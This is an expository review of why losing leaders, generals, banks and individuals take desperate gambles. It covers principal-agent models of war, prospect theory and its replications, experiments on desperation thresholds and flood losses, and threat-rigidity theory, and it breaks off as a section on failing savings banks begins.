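A leader who wants a military gamble usually needs commanders to carry it out, and their interests may differ from the leader's. In Kedziora and Stone's *Rulers and Generals* (2009), a ruler relies on a general to judge conditions at the front, which favour attack half the time. A competent general always judges them correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than chance, and nobody knows for certain which kind the general is. Attacking may improve or worsen the army's position, while defending preserves it. The ruler sees what the general did and what happened, then keeps or replaces him. The general wants to win the war, keep his command and avoid punishment.

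His behaviour depends on how severely the ruler punishes dismissed generals and on whether the ruler thinks him more competent than his likely replacement.

| | Ruler trusts him more than the replacement | Ruler trusts him less than the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Light punishment | attacks when conditions look favourable | attacks when conditions look favourable |
| Severe punishment | never attacks | always attacks |

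If dismissal is painless enough, a patriotic general decides whether to attack or defend by his own judgment of the conditions. When they look bad, he would rather be replaced than lose a battle. If dismissal brings severe punishment, he considers what the ruler will learn about his competence. Defending reveals nothing new, so a trusted general who defends keeps his command, while an attack might fail and lose him the ruler's trust. A distrusted general is certain to lose his command if he defends, so attacking gives him his only chance of changing the ruler's mind, even in conditions he believes are unfavourable.

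Commanders therefore share a losing leader's incentive to gamble when they have already lost their ruler's confidence and have reason to fear dismissal. A general can lose that confidence through a run of defeats, so he may be too timid early in a war and reckless later. Kedziora and Stone think autocrats suffer most from this, because their generals know that no law or court will protect them from mistreatment after dismissal.

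Some desperate attacks in the model need no such explanation. When the army is close to total defeat, the general attacks regardless of what he sees, because the present position is worth so little that even a doubtful attack is better on average. The ruler would want this too. Such an attack is a long shot, like the dying patient's operation. But a distrusted general who attacks when he should have defended is gambling for resurrection, because attacking is worse on average for the country.

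Kedziora and Stone illustrate the model with the Second World War. Winston Churchill complained constantly that his generals in North Africa were too cautious, but he usually let them decide. In 1941 Claude Auchinleck refused to attack in September and persuaded Churchill to wait until November. Churchill dismissed both Auchinleck and his predecessor, Archibald Wavell, but neither had to fear for his life, as Adolf Hitler's generals did. Hans von Sponeck, a German corps commander, lost his command and went to prison after the fighting in the Crimea in December 1941, and the regime executed him in 1944.

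The German half of the comparison fits the model less well. Many of the generals whom Kedziora and Stone describe asked to withdraw, even when they knew that Hitler distrusted them and had seen him dismiss others for the same request. At Stalingrad, Hitler insisted on holding the city, while the army's chief of staff argued for a breakout. The recklessness in these cases came mostly from the ruler. The model predicts that Erwin Rommel, whom Hitler trusted, would be timid, but he took unauthorised risks. Kedziora and Stone acknowledge him as a striking counter-example and leave statistical tests for later work.

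### How much depends on the assumptions

Leaders in Goemans and Fey's model can choose as much variance as they want, but real leaders have to find a way to create it. Goemans and Fey suggest that a leader can strip one part of the front to mass troops for a breakthrough elsewhere, or try something new, such as an untested weapon or a limited war that might grow into a larger one. They concede that the ideal gamble may not be available. If the army of the leader who expects 0.3 can shift the outcome by only 0.1 either way, a single gamble is useless, just as small bets are useless to the owners of an insolvent bank.

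Such a leader could instead take a series of small gambles. If each gamble were fair and took no lives or money, continuing until the outcome reached either 0.5 or 0 would still save the leader 60 per cent of the time. But battles take both, so a leader who has to fight many of them is like a casino gambler who makes many small bets at bad odds. A real army that is winning can also hold back reserves to contain a breakthrough, whereas in the model neither side can reduce the other's risk. Leaders who expect to lose may therefore want to gamble much more often than they find a gamble worth taking.

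In Downs and Rocke's model, citizens judge a war by its result. Grady (2008), in *Battles as Information*, considers what happens if they judge it while it is still being fought. They might remove a leader before a long gamble could succeed, which would spare the country some of the losses. But a leader who has to keep public support from month to month may start gambling earlier, and try for quick victories.

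The assumption that voters can't promise leniency is harder to assess. Goemans and Fey note that voters would be better off if they could commit not to punish leaders who start from a bad position. But the promise can only influence a leader before the outcome, and nothing stops voters from breaking it afterwards. That still doesn't explain why they would want to break it. Everyone in Goemans and Fey's model is fully informed, so a defeat reveals nothing new about the leader, and they simply assume that support falls when the outcome is worse. Kedziora and Stone's ruler has a better reason to punish a defeat, because it is evidence that the general is incompetent.

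Voters might need to offer a losing leader only a small chance of staying in office to make peace the better choice. In the example based on Downs and Rocke, a leader who fights on has a 10 per cent chance of staying. If voters kept 11 per cent of the leaders who made peace early, losing leaders would prefer peace, and the threat of removal would deter rash wars almost as well as before. This would be difficult because voters would have to keep a few failed leaders and dismiss the rest for the same failure.

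A promise about life after office is easier to keep, because courts and laws can enforce it against an angry successor. In the three-regime example, a guarantee of safe retirement after a modest defeat would make the in-between leader settle, but it wouldn't sway a leader who cares only about office.

A country can also change leaders before it makes peace. Croco argues in *Peace at What Price?* that voters and rivals are much more likely to punish a leader for failing to win if they can credibly link that leader to the decision to enter the war. A successor who had no part in that decision has less to fear from a poor settlement. If Croco is right, two leaders of the same country, facing the same enemy and the same prospects, can have different reasons to gamble, and a theory based only on regime type cannot explain the difference.

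## Laboratory evidence on risk seeking over losses

People in laboratory experiments have no creditors to pass losses to and no office to keep. If they still choose a gamble that is worse on average, limited liability and survival thresholds are probably not the reason, and the psychological explanation becomes more plausible.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92 per cent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 per cent preferred the sure 3,000, although the gamble would have won 3,200 on average. The money was hypothetical, but 3,000 pounds was about what the median Israeli household took home in a month.

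This reversal between gains and losses is called the reflection effect. It was hard to explain with expected utility theory, the standard account at the time, in which people care about their final wealth and so have no reason to treat a change differently because it is a loss.

### The parts of prospect theory

In prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often what they already have.

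A value function then converts the size of a gain or loss into how much it matters to the person. Each additional pound matters a little less than the one before, so going from a loss of 3,000 to a loss of 4,000 hurts less than losing the first 1,000. This favours gambling when every option is a loss, because the extra loss if the gamble fails hurts relatively little.

Loss aversion makes the value function steeper for losses than for gains. Losing 100 hurts more than winning 100 pleases.

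Finally, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, so an 80 per cent chance of a loss influences their decision less than it should.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on these parts. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions comparing gambles with sure amounts of money. The formulas are:

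- value of gaining x: x^α
- value of losing x: −λ · x^β
- weight of probability p: p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), where c is γ for gains and δ for losses

| Parameter | What it controls | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | how quickly additional gains and losses stop mattering | 0.88 for both |
| λ | how much more losses count than gains | 2.25 |
| γ | distortion of the probabilities of gains | 0.61 |
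| δ | distortion of the probabilities of losses | 0.69 |

If α, β, λ, γ and δ were all 1, the person would choose the option with the highest average outcome. The 1992 version also has a rule for gambles with several different gains or several different losses, but the examples here don't use it.

If the sure loss of 3,000 in the 1979 choice counts as 1.00, the formulas make a loss of 4,000 count as (4,000/3,000)^0.88, or about 1.29. The 80 per cent chance of that loss has a weight of about 0.67, so the gamble counts as 1.29 × 0.67, or about 0.86. This is less than 1.00, so a person with the median parameters prefers the gamble even though its average loss is larger.

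With these parameters, the preference for the gamble depends on probability weighting. If the 80 per cent chance had a weight of 0.80, the gamble would count as 1.03 times the sure loss, and the person would accept the sure loss. Even with probability weighting, the person would accept the sure loss if the possible loss were above about 4,700. A gamble with an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,700 loses about 3,800 on average, roughly a quarter more than the sure loss. With these parameters, prospect theory can therefore explain why someone takes a somewhat worse gamble, but not why someone takes an 80 per cent chance of losing twice as much.

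### Likely and unlikely losses

People gamble over only some kinds of loss. Tversky and Kahneman found that attitudes to risk depend on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and on how likely it is. They called this the fourfold pattern. The table shows four of their gambles and the sure amount that the median student considered equivalent to each.

| Gamble | Average | Equivalent sure amount | Attitude to risk |
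|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | seeks it |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | avoids it |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | avoids it |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | seeks it |

The median student would pay $8 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, which is why people buy insurance at more than its average payout. But the same student wouldn't pay $90 to avoid a 95 per cent chance of losing $100, even though that gamble loses $95 on average. Over losses, students made risk-seeking choices 87 per cent of the time when the probability of loss was at least 50 per cent, and cautious choices 80 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent or less. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes: caution about unlikely losses and likely gains, and risk seeking over likely losses and unlikely gains.

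For desperate actors, the relevant case is a likely loss. A leader who is losing a war can accept a settlement, which is a sure loss, or fight on, which will probably bring a larger loss but may bring none. A secure leader facing a small chance of disaster is more like the student with the 5 per cent chance of losing $100, and prospect theory predicts that this leader will give up something to be safe. The same leader could therefore be cautious early in a war and reckless later without any change of character.

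A leader's general reputation for boldness may not help much in predicting whether they will gamble when facing losses. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk seeking or risk aversion, since the students who took the most risk with one kind of gamble didn't consistently take the most with another. Individual answers were also noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55.

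The most these students could lose was a hypothetical $400, and people may behave differently when a loss would ruin them.

### Why loss aversion usually favours caution

In prospect theory, loss aversion is separate from the willingness to gamble to avoid a loss, and the two often have opposite effects. People sometimes use "loss aversion" to mean that willingness to gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman measured loss aversion by asking students how large a win they would need to accept an even chance of winning or losing. The median student needed a possible win of $61 to risk losing $25, $202 to risk losing $100, and $280 to risk losing $150. A student with these preferences would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $150, although the bet gains $25 on average.

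In a choice between two losses, such as the one from 1979, the loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies both sides and so doesn't affect the choice. If a gamble can also end in a gain, a larger λ makes that gain count for less relative to the losses. When one option is certain, stronger loss aversion can therefore make a person refuse a gamble they would otherwise have accepted, but it can never make them accept one they would have refused.

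A desperate actor who is also loss averse should want to get back to the reference point and care much less about going beyond it. The leader in Goemans and Fey's model, who aims for an outcome just good enough to keep office, would choose a similar gamble for a different reason.

### The same outcomes in different words

Prospect theory also implies that people will choose differently if a change of wording moves their reference point. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1981 with what became known as the disease problem. They asked people to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 Americans and choose between two programmes for fighting it. Some people read that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read the same programmes described by the number of deaths. 400 people would die under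 the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When they mentioned deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

A cap on losses or a survival threshold depends on outcomes, so neither can explain a choice that changes when only the wording does. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so people who chose the gamble did not accept a worse average outcome. In the 1979 choice the gamble did have the worse average, which makes that choice closer to gambling for resurrection.

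Later experiments have usually found the same effect, but smaller. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 research teams repeated the disease problem for a joint study in 2014, the effect was about half to two-thirds of its original size.

Gaines ran a version with 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, when a choice about disease policy no longer seemed far-fetched. He asked them how their own state should relax its pandemic restrictions. The certain option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when he described it in terms of lives saved, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason is that his lives-saved wording repeated the total of 600, which made it easier to see that the options were equal on average.

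Framing may still matter when people take a decision seriously. In Gaines's data, the gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. He also collected 11 other estimates from the first year of the pandemic. Most were at least as large as the 2014 result, but none matched the original.

Part of the effect may come from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the 400 who will die, while the description of the gamble covers both possibilities. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, studied how varying this information changes the effect. On a poster about this work, DeKay (2024) reported that complete descriptions of both options halved the usual effect, but it remained statistically significant in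 the two larger samples. He then repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who closely matched the American population, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. The effect survived, as the title of DeKay's *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026) indicates.

### Repeating the 1979 experiments in 19 countries

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) ran the most thorough check on the original paper in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*. In the summer of 2019 they put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They adjusted the amounts to keep them in roughly the same proportion to local incomes as in the original. Everyone answered all 17 questions online, in random order, and the money was again hypothetical.

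In 1979, people showed a clear preference on 16 of the questions. When the researchers combined all the countries, 15 of those 16 again produced a clear preference in the same direction, including the choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. But the preferences were usually weaker. When the researchers analysed each country and question separately, 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than the originals.

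The theory depends more on comparisons between pairs of questions, such as the same choice with gains and with losses. Twelve of the 13 comparisons replicated in the combined data, and ten replicated in every country. The three that did not replicate in every country all concerned the reflection effect, which replicated in only 73 per cent of tests overall. These failures were concentrated in certain kinds of choice, so they are weaker evidence against the claim that people seek risk over losses than the overall rate suggests.

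| The choice, offered once as gains and once as losses | Countries where the reversal replicated |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000, or 3,000 for certain | 19 of 19 |
| 45% chance of 6,000, or 90% chance of 3,000 | 19 of 19 |
| 0.1% chance of 6,000, or 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 16 of 19 |
| 0.1% chance of 5,000, or 5 for certain | 12 of 19 |
| 20% chance of 4,000, or 25% chance of 3,000 | 3 of 19 |

The reversal appeared in every country in the two choices where one option was a certain or very likely loss of 3,000. These choices come closest to the situation of an actor who expects ruin if it does not change course. The reversal was less reliable when the certain loss was only 5, or when every possible loss was unlikely. In the choice between a 20 and a 25 per cent chance, people split evenly on both gains and losses, so they had no preference to reverse.

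These results describe groups and are less useful for predicting what one person will do. Ruggeri and colleagues found that prospect theory was compatible with 91 per cent of the choice patterns in their data, but expected utility theory could also account for almost half of these. Across 13 comparisons, people most often showed five patterns that only prospect theory could explain. Ruggeri and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Millroth and colleagues, in which people most often showed two of the nine patterns tested and nobody showed all nine. Knowing only that a general is losing is a reason to expect more risk-taking than usual, but not a strong reason to expect it from that particular general.

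Researchers can't easily take a month's income from volunteers, so most of this evidence comes from hypothetical losses. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this matters little, because studies with and without real payments had produced broadly similar results. Their most striking example was an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students in the best-paid group earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even with the largest prizes, they valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at about three times its average payout. This is good evidence that people overweight small probabilities when the stakes are real. But the students could only win, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still gamble if they could lose as much.

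### The problem of the reference point

Experimenters can suggest a reference point through the wording of a question. Outside the laboratory, an observer has to infer the actor's reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available".

The savings bank from the first section shows how much the reference point matters. Its assets are $96 million and its debts $100 million. The bonds would bring its assets to $97 million. The property loan has a one-in-four chance of bringing them to $112 million, and otherwise leaves them at $88 million. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the owners bear every loss themselves and care only about gains and losses in the bank's assets. The table gives the value of each option under the median parameters for three possible reference points.

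| Reference point | Bonds | Property loan | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 million, the bank's assets today | gain 1 (value 1) | gain 16 or lose 8 (value −5) | bonds |
| $100 million, the level of its debts | lose 3 (value −6) | gain 12 or lose 12 (value −10) | bonds |
| $112 million, its assets a year ago, say | lose 15 (value −24) | lose nothing or lose 24 (value −23) | loan |

The owners make the loan only if they still compare the bank with what it used to be. If they measure from solvency, at $100 million, which an outsider might find the most natural reference point, they buy the bonds because the loan is so much worse on average. If they made the loan even then, we would need another explanation, such as limited liability or a strong wish to keep the bank open.

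An analyst who already knows what the owners did can always choose the row that matches. If the owners made the loan, the analyst can say they hadn't come to terms with last year's losses, and if they bought bonds, that they had. Prospect theory fits both decisions, so neither is evidence for it. Historians face the same problem when they apply the theory to a general or a head of government whose choice is already known.

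The theory is easier to test if the reference point is taken from evidence that existed before the choice. A bank's budget might show what its directors expected to have by the end of the year, and a government's war aims might show what it would count as a loss. Even then, people may have several reference points, and a public target may not be the one that influences the decision.

Another approach is to compare actors who are in the same position now but reached it by different routes. The bank described earlier, whose assets fell from $140 million to $130 million, could be compared with one that has the same debts and opportunities but whose assets rose from $120 million to $130 million. Only a reference point that lags behind events would make the first bank's owners keener to gamble, so a consistent difference between such pairs would support the psychological explanation. But finding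 no difference wouldn't refute prospect theory, because the first bank's owners might already have got used to their loss.

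## Experiments with ruinous stakes, earlier losses and professional decision makers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers choosing between losses they could have recovered from. The managers of a failing bank, by contrast, are professionals who have usually lost a great deal already and may be about to lose everything. Researchers have studied these differences one at a time, and some of the differences make people more cautious.

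### Adding the possibility of ruin

In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) recruited 237 managers from 53 firms in North America and Europe and got usable answers from 224. A computer program offered each manager a choice such as losing $10 for certain or taking an even chance of losing $20 or nothing, then varied the probabilities until the manager had no preference. The two options always had the same average, so the answers measured only how the managers felt about variance. When the losses were survivable, 71 per cent of managers were risk seeking.

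The researchers asked one group of 75 managers to decide on their company's behalf and multiplied the amounts by 100,000. They warned them that losing $20 million on a single choice would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. One series began with a choice between a certain loss of $10 million and a 50% chance of losing $20 million. The table, calculated from the percentages and test results in the paper, compares the same managers' attitudes with and without the threat of ruin.

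| | Cautious when ruin was possible | Risk seeking when ruin was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious over survivable losses | 27 | 7 |
| Risk seeking over survivable losses | 21 | 20 |

When ruin was possible, 64 per cent of these managers were cautious, but more than half of those had been cautious already. Only 21 of the 75 switched from risk seeking to caution, and 7 switched the other way, so the paper's abstract is wrong to state that 64 per cent "switched to risk averse behavior". Still, 59 of the 75 became less risk seeking to some degree. In two other groups the losses grew by the same proportion without threatening the firm, and the managers' attitudes did not change enough to pass the researchers' strict statistical test. The size of the loss alone is therefore unlikely to explain the caution.

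Senior managers were more cautious than junior ones, and the gap was wider when ruin was possible. That matters for predicting what companies do, since senior managers usually make the decisions that could bankrupt a firm.

The choices were hypothetical, and the managers were not a random sample. But the main limitation here is that only the gamble could ruin the company. A manager who refused it lost $10 million and stayed in business. The insolvent savings bank in the first section would close if it bought bonds, so its owners had no safe option. Laughhunn and colleagues showed that many people who would otherwise gamble over losses stop when the gamble threatens their survival, but they did not test what people do when refusing the gamble threatens it too.

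March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, argued that managers do not weigh averages against variances, as decision theory assumes. In their account, a manager may compare the firm's position with a performance target or with the point at which the firm would fail. A manager who is below the target and thinking about how to reach it notices opportunities and takes more risk. If the firm gets close to failure, attention may shift to survival, and dangers become more prominent than opportunities. The bankruptcy warning could have caused this shift in Laughhunn's managers.

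This would explain why two managers of the same struggling firm disagree about a risky plan. But it is hard to use for prediction, because an observer can rarely tell what a manager is attending to except from the choice itself. The account is also unclear about a manager who thinks only of survival and concludes that the firm will fail unless it gambles.

### When the safe option is not enough

Psychologists have created that situation on a small scale. *The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) reviews experiments in which people need a minimum number of points to earn money. Participants choose between a source that gives a steady number of points and one that varies more. They usually choose the steady source if it will get them to the minimum, and switch to the variable one if it won't. In most of these experiments the same people made both choices, so a stable taste for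 risk cannot explain the results. Some samples were tiny (one experiment had three participants), but an experiment with 115 Canadian students found the same pattern.

Mishra and colleagues (2012) varied what participants needed and whether the options were worded as gains or losses. People gambled more when they would otherwise fall short and, as prospect theory predicts, when the wording emphasised losses. According to Du Buisson de Courson, need had a considerably larger effect than wording. An explicit threshold can therefore influence people more than the reference point does.

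People in these games will also take gambles that harm others. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani and colleagues, 2023), players could work alone, cooperate or steal points from one another at the risk of a fine. They stole more often when they were below the minimum needed to qualify for a bonus. These games reproduce the structure of desperation, because the safe option fails, but players lose almost nothing if they fail. In this game the worst outcome was losing the small bonus, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what we can learn from it about real deprivation.

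### Living near a subsistence threshold

People who struggle to pay for food or rent face a real threshold, below which they can't meet their basic needs. The desperation threshold model predicts that they will be especially cautious when they can only just meet those needs and take more risk when they can't, as Goemans and Fey's model predicts for leaders. As people get poorer, their willingness to gamble should therefore fall and then rise again.

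De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, tested this prediction by surveying 232 adults in France and 240 in the United Kingdom every month for a year. Each survey offered seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure amount, which rose from €100 to €700. Anyone who chose the gamble five or more times must have turned down at least €500 for a gamble worth €400 on average. The researchers measured resources by household income relative to unavoidable costs such as rent and energy, and separately by how likely people thought they were to become destitute or lose their home or job.

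| Survey answers | Took more than four gambles | Took no gambles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 17% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to costs | 8% | 35% |
| Lowest 5% by how secure people felt | 12% | 24% |

People who felt least secure were twice as likely as the whole sample to prefer gambles with a lower average payoff. But even among them, the people who refused every gamble outnumbered those who preferred such gambles by two to one. The refusers took a sure €100 over an even chance of €800. Averaging everyone's choices would have hidden both patterns, and predicting that every desperate person would gamble would have been wrong most of the time.

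The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence that poor people differ more from one another. Two connected straight lines fitted to the data showed willingness to gamble falling as people felt less secure, then rising steeply among the least secure 4 per cent. With the income measure, the rise was not statistically reliable. A smooth curve did not fit reliably better than a straight line with either measure. People probably know more about their savings, debts and prospects than a survey of monthly income can measure. However, anxiety might make people both feel insecure and answer questions about gambling unusually, in which case insecurity would not be the cause.

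De Courson and colleagues also report that people tended to take less risk when their income fell relative to their costs. This fits the model's prediction that people above the threshold are cautious, since few people in the sample were below it. Nobody could lose money in the survey, even hypothetically, so it did not test whether people in need would risk what they still had.

Du Buisson de Courson's review describes a study by Kunreuther and Wright of farmers who risked their own food supply, in twentieth-century Bangladesh and the nineteenth-century American South. These farmers could either grow food or grow jute or cotton and buy food with the proceeds. Growing for sale made a farmer's food supply at least twice as variable. Owners of large farms planted more of these crops than owners of medium-sized ones, but owners of the smallest farms also planted a high proportion. The riskier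 crop often brought in more food on average as well, so planting it may have been a good bet, though a risky one, rather than gambling for resurrection. The review was not systematic, and Du Buisson de Courson warns that his way of searching favoured findings that fit the model.

Help from others makes it harder to say who is desperate, because someone with no money but a supportive family may be much further from ruin than they seem from their bank balance. For *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Participants described cheating, stealing or other risky acts only in rare cases of severe hardship when they had nobody to turn to.

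### The effect of an earlier loss

If a person's reference point lags behind events, a chance to recover a recent loss should be especially attractive. *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) found that an earlier loss often made people more cautious, unless the next gamble could cancel it. Someone who has just lost $30 may refuse an even chance of winning or losing $9, because winning would still leave them behind. The same person may prefer a one-in-three chance of $30 to a sure $10, because only the gamble can win back the whole loss. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect. They also found that people took more risk after a win, as if they were playing with the casino's money.

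How much people risk after a loss also depends on whether they regard it as final. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) had people bet on a lottery over several rounds. Before the last round, he made some of the people who were losing hand over the money and let the others carry their losses forward. Those who had paid then bet less, while the others bet more.

If this carries over to institutions, a bank that keeps bad loans on its books at their original value may be more inclined to gamble than one that has written them off. A government that has signed an unfavourable peace may take fewer risks than one that can still hope to avoid it. But limited liability and survival thresholds can produce the same behaviour, so testing this would require cases in which recognising the loss changed nothing else.

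The 2011 flood in Brisbane let researchers study much larger losses. *Variation in Risk Seeking Behavior in a Natural Experiment on Large Losses* (Page, Savage and Torgler, 2012) reports a survey of homeowners near the edge of the flooded area, conducted about two months after the water peaked. Each respondent could choose $10 or a $10 scratch card with a top prize of $500,000. The main analysis compared 94 owners whose homes had flooded with 107 whose homes had not.

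Owners of flooded homes were about 50 per cent more likely to choose the card. Owners' estimates of how much value their house had lost were about $70,000 higher where the water rose 75 centimetres above the lowest living area than where it stopped 75 centimetres below it. Nobody could have known exactly where the flood would stop, and the two groups had similar incomes, ages and previous house values. The flood is therefore a more convincing explanation for their different choices than any difference that existed beforehand.

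The evidence that the size of the loss drove the choice is weaker. Owners who reported larger losses were not reliably more likely to take the card. The relationship became statistically significant only when Page and colleagues used the height of the water to predict each owner's loss, which was meant to correct for inaccurate estimates. This method assumes that flooding affected the choice only through the money lost, but a flood also brings fear, disruption and dealings with insurers.

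Scratch cards normally pay back less than they cost on average, and this one offered at least a remote chance of recovering the loss. But it put only $10 at stake, and a homeowner who gives up $10 for a ticket may be unwilling to bet the remaining value of the house. The result is good evidence that people who have suffered a large loss become more interested in long shots, but much weaker evidence that they would risk ruin.

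Cameron and Shah (2011) found a different effect in rural Indonesia, where people were more cautious in areas that had suffered floods or earthquakes a few years earlier. They attributed this partly to lower incomes and partly to fear of another disaster. In Brisbane, owners of flooded homes also thought another flood more likely, but that belief did not predict their choice. The results could differ because the Indonesians had had years to get used to their losses, or because people had moved away from the affected areas in the meantime.

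### Politicians as experimental subjects

Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Despite careers that give them practice at risky decisions and reward good judgment, the politicians were more likely than the citizens to put further resources into a failing course of action because of what they had already spent. They were also more attached to whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo. Rewording a risky choice affected them strongly, as it does most people.

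In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) tested members of the Dutch parliament with standard gambles for real money and with hypothetical political decisions. The members departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. When a decision affected both votes and policy, votes had more influence than policy on what the members counted as a gain or a loss.

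Politicians still show the laboratory pattern, although the studies disagree about whether they show it more or less strongly than other people. The finding about votes could help an analyst choose a reference point before a decision instead of after it. If a leader's expected vote is lower than at the last election, the analyst would predict more risk-taking. But experimenters cannot threaten legislators with real removal from office. And a politician in trouble may continue as before if attachment to the status quo is strong enough.

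### Why threatened organisations may become rigid

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton made this kind of persistence central to a rival theory in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They proposed that a threatened organisation considers less information and concentrates control in fewer people, and that its members then fall back on what they know best. The theory predicts that a failing firm will cut costs, tighten procedures and do more of what it did before, rather than make the bold departure that the gambling models predict.

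Staw and colleagues assembled evidence about individuals, groups and organisations. People under stress notice less outside their main task and rely more on well-practised responses. Groups facing an outside threat tend to look to their leaders and put pressure on dissenters. Organisations in crisis often move decisions to the top and economise. They thought these reactions could be useful when the threat was familiar, because the established response might be the right one, but harmful when circumstances had changed.

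These findings are relevant, but they don't establish that organisations avoid risk when they expect ruin. Stress in a laboratory differs greatly from insolvency, and a committee can behave differently from its individual members. Much of the evidence also concerns how people process information and who makes decisions, rather than how much risk they take. A single frightened leader whom nobody can overrule might find it easier to order a desperate gamble.

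Rigid behaviour is not always safe either. The insolvent thrifts that kept their old fixed-rate mortgages were betting on interest rates without changing anything they did. A general who orders the same costly attack again may be gambling or unable to think of anything else. The theories differ most clearly when an organisation's only real chance of survival is an unfamiliar gamble. The models predict that it will take the gamble, whereas threat rigidity predicts that it may never seriously consider it.

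Audia and Greve suggest that poor performance can lead managers to take either more risk or less, depending on whether they see it as a gap they can repair or a threat to the firm's existence. They argue that a firm with plenty of resources can take more risk after disappointing results because it can survive a failed attempt, while a firm with few resources is more likely to become cautious. This reverses the prediction of the option models, in which owners with the least capital have the most to gain from a gamble. Both views could be right, since an owner with limited liability may want a gamble that a frightened manager refuses.

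### Choosing which extinction risk to reduce

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied how 2,072 people in Princeton's online experiments made decisions about several possible catastrophes, any one of which would be final. Participants imagined directing an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent threats to humanity. For each threat, they saw how likely the disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability.

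Humanity survives only if it survives every threat, so the overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Suppose the chance of surviving a threat is s with no spending, and spending the full budget on it would raise that chance by a. Spending a share v of the budget then gives a chance of s + a·v, and the aim is to maximise the product of these chances across all the threats. The money should go first to the threat with the lowest ratio of s to a. Spending raises the chance of surviving that threat, and so raises its ratio. Once the ratio matches the next lowest, the two threats should share any further spending.

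Suppose there are only two threats. Spending the full budget on threat A would raise humanity's chance of surviving it from 20 to 70 per cent. Spending it all on threat B would raise the chance of surviving that threat from 60 to 90 per cent.

| Spending | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Half on each | 45% | 75% | 34% |
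| All on A | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| All on B | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Participants tended to divide the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to threats that money could reduce substantially, but paid too little attention to how likely humanity was to survive each threat before any money was spent. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers, which gave these starting chances only about a quarter of the weight that the best allocations required. Describing the choices in terms of survival instead of disaster did not help, and neither did telling people by how much the full budget would multiply each chance of survival.

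The experiments did not offer anyone a choice between a safe option and a gamble, so they can't show whether people become risk seeking when extinction is possible. But they do concern a calculation a desperate actor would have to make. Suppose a drastic action would raise the chance of surviving A by 20 percentage points but lower the chance of surviving B by 15. If those chances start at 20 and 60 per cent, the action raises the chance of surviving both from 12 to 18 per cent. If the chance of surviving A starts at 70 per cent instead, the same action lowers the chance of surviving both from 42 to 40.5 per cent.

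Whether the action is reckless or sensible therefore depends heavily on how likely A is to end in disaster anyway, and participants used this kind of information least well. An actor who is too pessimistic about A could take the action in good faith and make everyone less safe. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision makers complete plans, each with its overall chance of survival, so they don't have to combine the separate risks themselves. They tested members of the public, and think researchers should repeat the experiments with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions about how governments would choose.

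## Statistical studies of failing banks and distressed companies

Researchers have used the accounts of banks and companies to test whether they take more risk as they approach failure. The stakes are as high as the theory requires, because a firm can lose everything, whereas volunteers in an experiment seldom lose anything they can't replace. But accounts rarely show what managers believed when they made a decision.

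### The savings and loan crisis

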